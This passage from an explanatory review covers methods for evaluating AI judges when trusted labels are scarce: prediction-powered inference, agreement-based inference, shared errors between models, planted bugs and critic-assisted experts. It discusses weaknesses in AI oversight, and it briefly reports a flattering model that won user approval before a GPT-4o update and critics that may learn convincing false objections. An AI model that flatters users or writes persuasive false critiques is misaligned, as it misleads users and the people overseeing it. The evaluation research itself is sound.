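The main real-world test by Lee and colleagues has the same limit. They used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and set aside 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors. Correcting for these errors removed nearly all the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the "true" win rate here is the rate at which people voted for the chatbot, so the experiment is good evidence that the method recovers votes.

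The same thing happens when a model supplies the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

Faulty labels can also mislead an evaluator about whether a correction improves a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove a judge's preference for longer answers. The correction helped on a benchmark whose human labels did not reward padding. On SummEval, where human scores rose with the length of a summary, it reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. It also hurt slightly on a dataset that GPT-4 had ranked, because GPT-4 rewards detail too. Longer summaries may be better, so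 the drop on SummEval could be a real loss. On the GPT-4 rankings, an evaluator can't tell whether the correction damaged the judge or removed a bias that both models share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few trusted labels with many judge verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe its basic form:

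estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on the small set.

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. An expert checks another 200 and finds 120 correct, but the judge accepted 140 of them. The judge's acceptance rate is 10 points too high on the checked answers, so we estimate that 60% of the 10,000 are correct.

The method doesn't require the judge's error rates, but the checked answers must be a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. An evaluator therefore needs new trusted labels for each chatbot.

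A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version of the method therefore weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they track the trusted labels, and ignores them if they don't track the labels at all. With unlimited verdicts, the most it can do is multiply the value of each trusted label by

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.29 and the factor is 1.4. The 200 labels are then worth 280, and the margin of error shrinks from 7 points to 6.

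### The limit on saving labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can do better, and that the gain is small for the models evaluators most want to test. If the judge grades a model's answers no more accurately than the model answers the questions, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is at most 2, so even a perfect correction can only halve the number of trusted labels an evaluator needs.

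If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a judge that catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones is 90% accurate. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is 0.44, so each trusted label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. A second judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate, but it saves no labels because its verdicts have no correlation with the truth.

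The proof assumes that each answer is right or wrong, that the evaluator picks the answers to check at random, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the method uses only the verdicts and labels, without modeling how a question's content affects them. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. A better way of choosing which answers to check might save somewhat more, but in their experiments it rarely raised the factor above 2 for leading models.

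The most important assumption is that the judge is no better at its task than the model is at its own. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the gain rises from 2 to 4. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below 2 except when the best judges of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they grade, and there may be no judge that is clearly better than a developer's newest model.

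Without any trusted labels, such a judge can badly misrank models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. The judge is wrong on those additional questions, so it marks the models' correct answers as wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that it would rank these models in exactly the reverse order. In a more realistic test on multiple-choice questions, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Although 79% of those answers were right, the ranking of the ten best models was badly distorted.

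The same mathematics applies to people. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model, the crowd's labels are much less useful than trusted ones.

### Inferring the truth from several graders

An evaluator with no trusted labels can still try to work out who is right from the pattern of agreement among several graders. The best-known method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It treats the right verdict on each item as hidden and estimates it together with every grader's error rates:

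1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each grader's q₁ and q₀ against that guess.
3. Use those rates to work out how likely each verdict is to be right, giving more weight to better graders.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A good grader can then outvote several poor ones. Suppose one grader is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and an answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong before grading. If the good grader accepts the answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

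It may seem strange that agreement alone can reveal accuracy, but the calculation is simple when each grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. Let a₁₂ be the agreement rate between graders 1 and 2, and let r₁ and r₂ be their accuracies. If their errors are independent, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1).

Three graders give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the accuracies work out as 90%, 80% and 70%. (The equations would also hold if all three were wrong that often, so the evaluator has to assume that the graders are usually right.)

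This method is fragile because it assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If graders 2 and 3 were two copies of the same judge, which is right 70% of the time, they would always agree with each other, and each would agree with the 90% grader on 66% of items. The same equations would then give the copies an accuracy of 100% and the 90% grader an accuracy of 66%, because the method treats the copies' shared mistakes as the truth and counts the 90% grader's correct verdicts on those items as errors.

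Model judges can make errors similar enough to distort estimates of accuracy, even when the judges aren't exact copies of one another. On pairs of answers about health, Mukherjee and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.445 between two model judges and only 0.128 between a judge and the human raters. If the Dawid–Skene method were fitted to a panel with many such judges and a few people, it would tend to underestimate the people's accuracy, even if they were right.

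Agreement between judges can still help an evaluator choose which ones experts should test. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* used it to compare judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two of the three locally run judges agreed with two commercial judges about as closely as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The researchers don't treat this as evidence of accuracy, since judges may share a bias. They propose that experts grade the answers independently next.

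A few trusted labels can make the inference more reliable. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge one another's feedback and their own, which gave 196 acceptance rates. They assumed that each rate follows the formula for p given earlier, with one unknown accuracy for each writer and two unknown error rates for each judge, or 42 unknowns in total. They then used expert labels for some of the writers to constrain the estimates.

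With five labelled writers, the method's largest error in estimating a writer's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for the best voting rule tested and 17.6 points for the worst single judge. The method uses only overall acceptance rates, so it isn't affected when several judges overlook the same piece of feedback. However, it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for all writers, so its estimates can be less accurate if a judge is more lenient towards some of them.

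### Errors that models share

Judges do seem to be more lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answer, including the same wrong one. They adjusted for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

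similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies but independent errors would produce. It looks like Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance from how often each model is right instead of how often it picks each option. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

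The researchers had nine judges grade open-ended answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

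More generally, among models of equal accuracy, every judge tended to give higher scores to those whose answers resembled its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Using a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

Goel and colleagues then grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. They were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which suggests that the trend can't be explained just by stronger models missing mainly hard questions and all models making the same mistakes on those.

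All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests. Free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways, so models may share fewer errors on them. The study also shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less similar to another's without changing its abilities. An evaluator should still measure shared errors before treating five judges' opinions as independent.

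Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where their errors had differed most from those of the smaller models. An evaluator using the same faulty labels would have counted many of these improvements as mistakes.

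### Planted errors

None of these methods can completely replace trusted labels, which are hardest to get when even experts struggle to check an answer. One solution is to insert a mistake into an answer and record where it is, so the evaluator knows what a judge should find.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the programmers were supposed to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

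The planted bugs helped people evaluate critiques. Contractors who compared several critiques of a program agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. OpenAI used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, although the researchers measured this with GPT-4 instead of people.

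Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough.

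Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a judge missed. If a judge finds 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 real ones that experts confirm, it has probably found about 60% of the real ones too, so there were about 50 and it missed about 20. The estimate is right only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

In OpenAI's data, planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's work. But the caught bugs were relatively easy to find, since someone had noticed them. Real bugs that nobody has noticed could be harder to find than either kind, so a judge's results on planted bugs are weak evidence of how often it would find the unnoticed ones. A judge could also learn to recognize signs of editing. OpenAI tested for this by training models to tell whether code had been altered, and the task was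 difficult for small models.

False alarms are harder to measure this way. The original answer may also contain real mistakes, so a complaint about something other than the planted error may be correct. An evaluator has to check a sample of those complaints before counting them against the judge.

### Later outcomes

An evaluator can test a judge on answers that are hard to check now but will be easy to check later. For example, the judge can pick the better of two sales forecasts or predict whether a repair will stop a program from crashing. The evaluator stores the verdict and scores it when the outcome is known. This test doesn't require a rater to be right about the answer, and if the judge was trained before the event, the outcome can't have been in its training data.

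Testing judges against outcomes takes many cases, and the judges may be out of date by the time enough outcomes are known. Suppose one judge is right about 70% of outcomes and another about 65%, and they disagree on a quarter of them. An evaluator would need about 380 outcomes before the gap between them exceeded its margin of error.

Outcomes are also noisy. Luck can make a well-reasoned forecast fail or a careless one come true, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning. Over many cases the luck should even out, but the outcomes are still evidence only about what they measure. For example, a program that hasn't crashed after a month may still have a security flaw that nobody has exploited.

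The problem is more serious if the judge's verdict decides which outcomes the evaluator sees. Suppose a company installs only the repairs that its judge accepts. It will learn how many of those fail, but not how many of the rejected repairs would have worked. It can't calculate q₀ or q₁ from these results, and a judge that rejected all but the most obvious repairs would have an excellent record. Where the risk is small, the company can also install a random sample of the rejected repairs.

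Outcomes that measure approval can also repeat the raters' mistakes. A higher rating or a returning customer shows that someone was satisfied, but the answer may still have been wrong. In the user trial before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, users' approval made a flattering model look successful.

### Formal proof and running code

A computer can check some work that is too long or difficult for a person to follow. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a reviewer doesn't need to understand the steps. Running a program shows what it does on a given input. Confident wording and familiar style can bias human raters and model judges, but they don't affect the results of these checks.

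One of Findeis and colleagues' judges nearly doubled its accuracy on difficult programming problems by running code. A checker can also supply the reference label, and the evaluator then tests the judge's verdict against it.

A computer may check a different question from the one the user asked. A proof assistant guarantees that a formal statement is true, but somebody has to translate the original question into that statement, and a small mistake can make it easier to prove or change its meaning. For the disease question, a program could simulate a million people and calculate what percentage of those who test positive are ill. If the programmer misread the question and assumed that the test is never wrong for healthy people, the program would run without errors and return 100%. A person therefore still has to check the formal statement or the set-up of the simulation, which is usually much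 shorter than the proof or the results.

Tests also cover only the inputs someone chose, so the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study could pass the easy tests. A proof covers every input but requires a precise specification, which is difficult to write for a large program and which nobody can write for good advice or a fair summary.

### Experts with model critics

When work can't be checked by proving or running it, an evaluator can give experts a model that points out possible mistakes. The experts then check whether each objection is right. This should be easier than searching the whole answer, just as it is easier to confirm that a cited article doesn't exist than to notice the false citation in a long judgment.

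McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, the assisted reviewers wrote substantially more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than those of unassisted reviewers.

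The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the model reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw flawless-rated answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

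The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate check that didn't select answers this way. Reviewers might have found more faults in the flagged answers even without the critic's comments. They also saw the critique before reaching a verdict, so anchoring may have raised the 24%. Showing the critique to a random half of the reviewers of the same answers would separate these effects.

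Critics that write longer critiques find more bugs but also report more that don't exist. OpenAI's method lets developers choose the balance by rewarding a critique for each extra passage it comments on. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance produces the best labels. They also didn't test whether a chatbot trained on critic-assisted labels writes better code, and most of the programs they used were short.

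An expert may not be able to tell when a critic is wrong. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of its critiques, so it could learn to write objections that sound convincing, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write convincing answers. The planted bugs reduce this risk because the people who rated those critiques knew about at least one real mistake, but they might not recognize a false objection to another part of the program. In Kumar and colleagues' more recent experiment, a judge's comments made a model's work worse. People may be better than models at ignoring bad advice, but the experiment did not test people.

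A critic can make labels more accurate but worse for testing a judge. Suppose experts are right on 80% of difficult items when they work alone. With a critic's help, they are right on 90% of the items where the critic is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. The critic improves their accuracy when it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises to 84%.

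Now suppose the evaluator uses these labels to test a judge that is also right 80% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the critic. The judge would agree with the unassisted experts on 68% of items if their errors were unrelated to its own. It agrees with the assisted experts on 80%, although the judge hasn't changed. An equally accurate judge whose errors were unrelated to the critic's would agree with the assisted experts on only 70%. The evaluator would therefore prefer the judge that shares the critic's mistakes, even though it is no more accurate.

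Choosing a critic from a different model family may reduce this effect, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it won't remove it. Measuring how easily the critic misleads the experts is safer. The evaluator can tell the experts that some objections will be false, insert false objections into a random share of the critiques, and count how many of the false ones the experts accept. Experts should also record a verdict before they see any critique.
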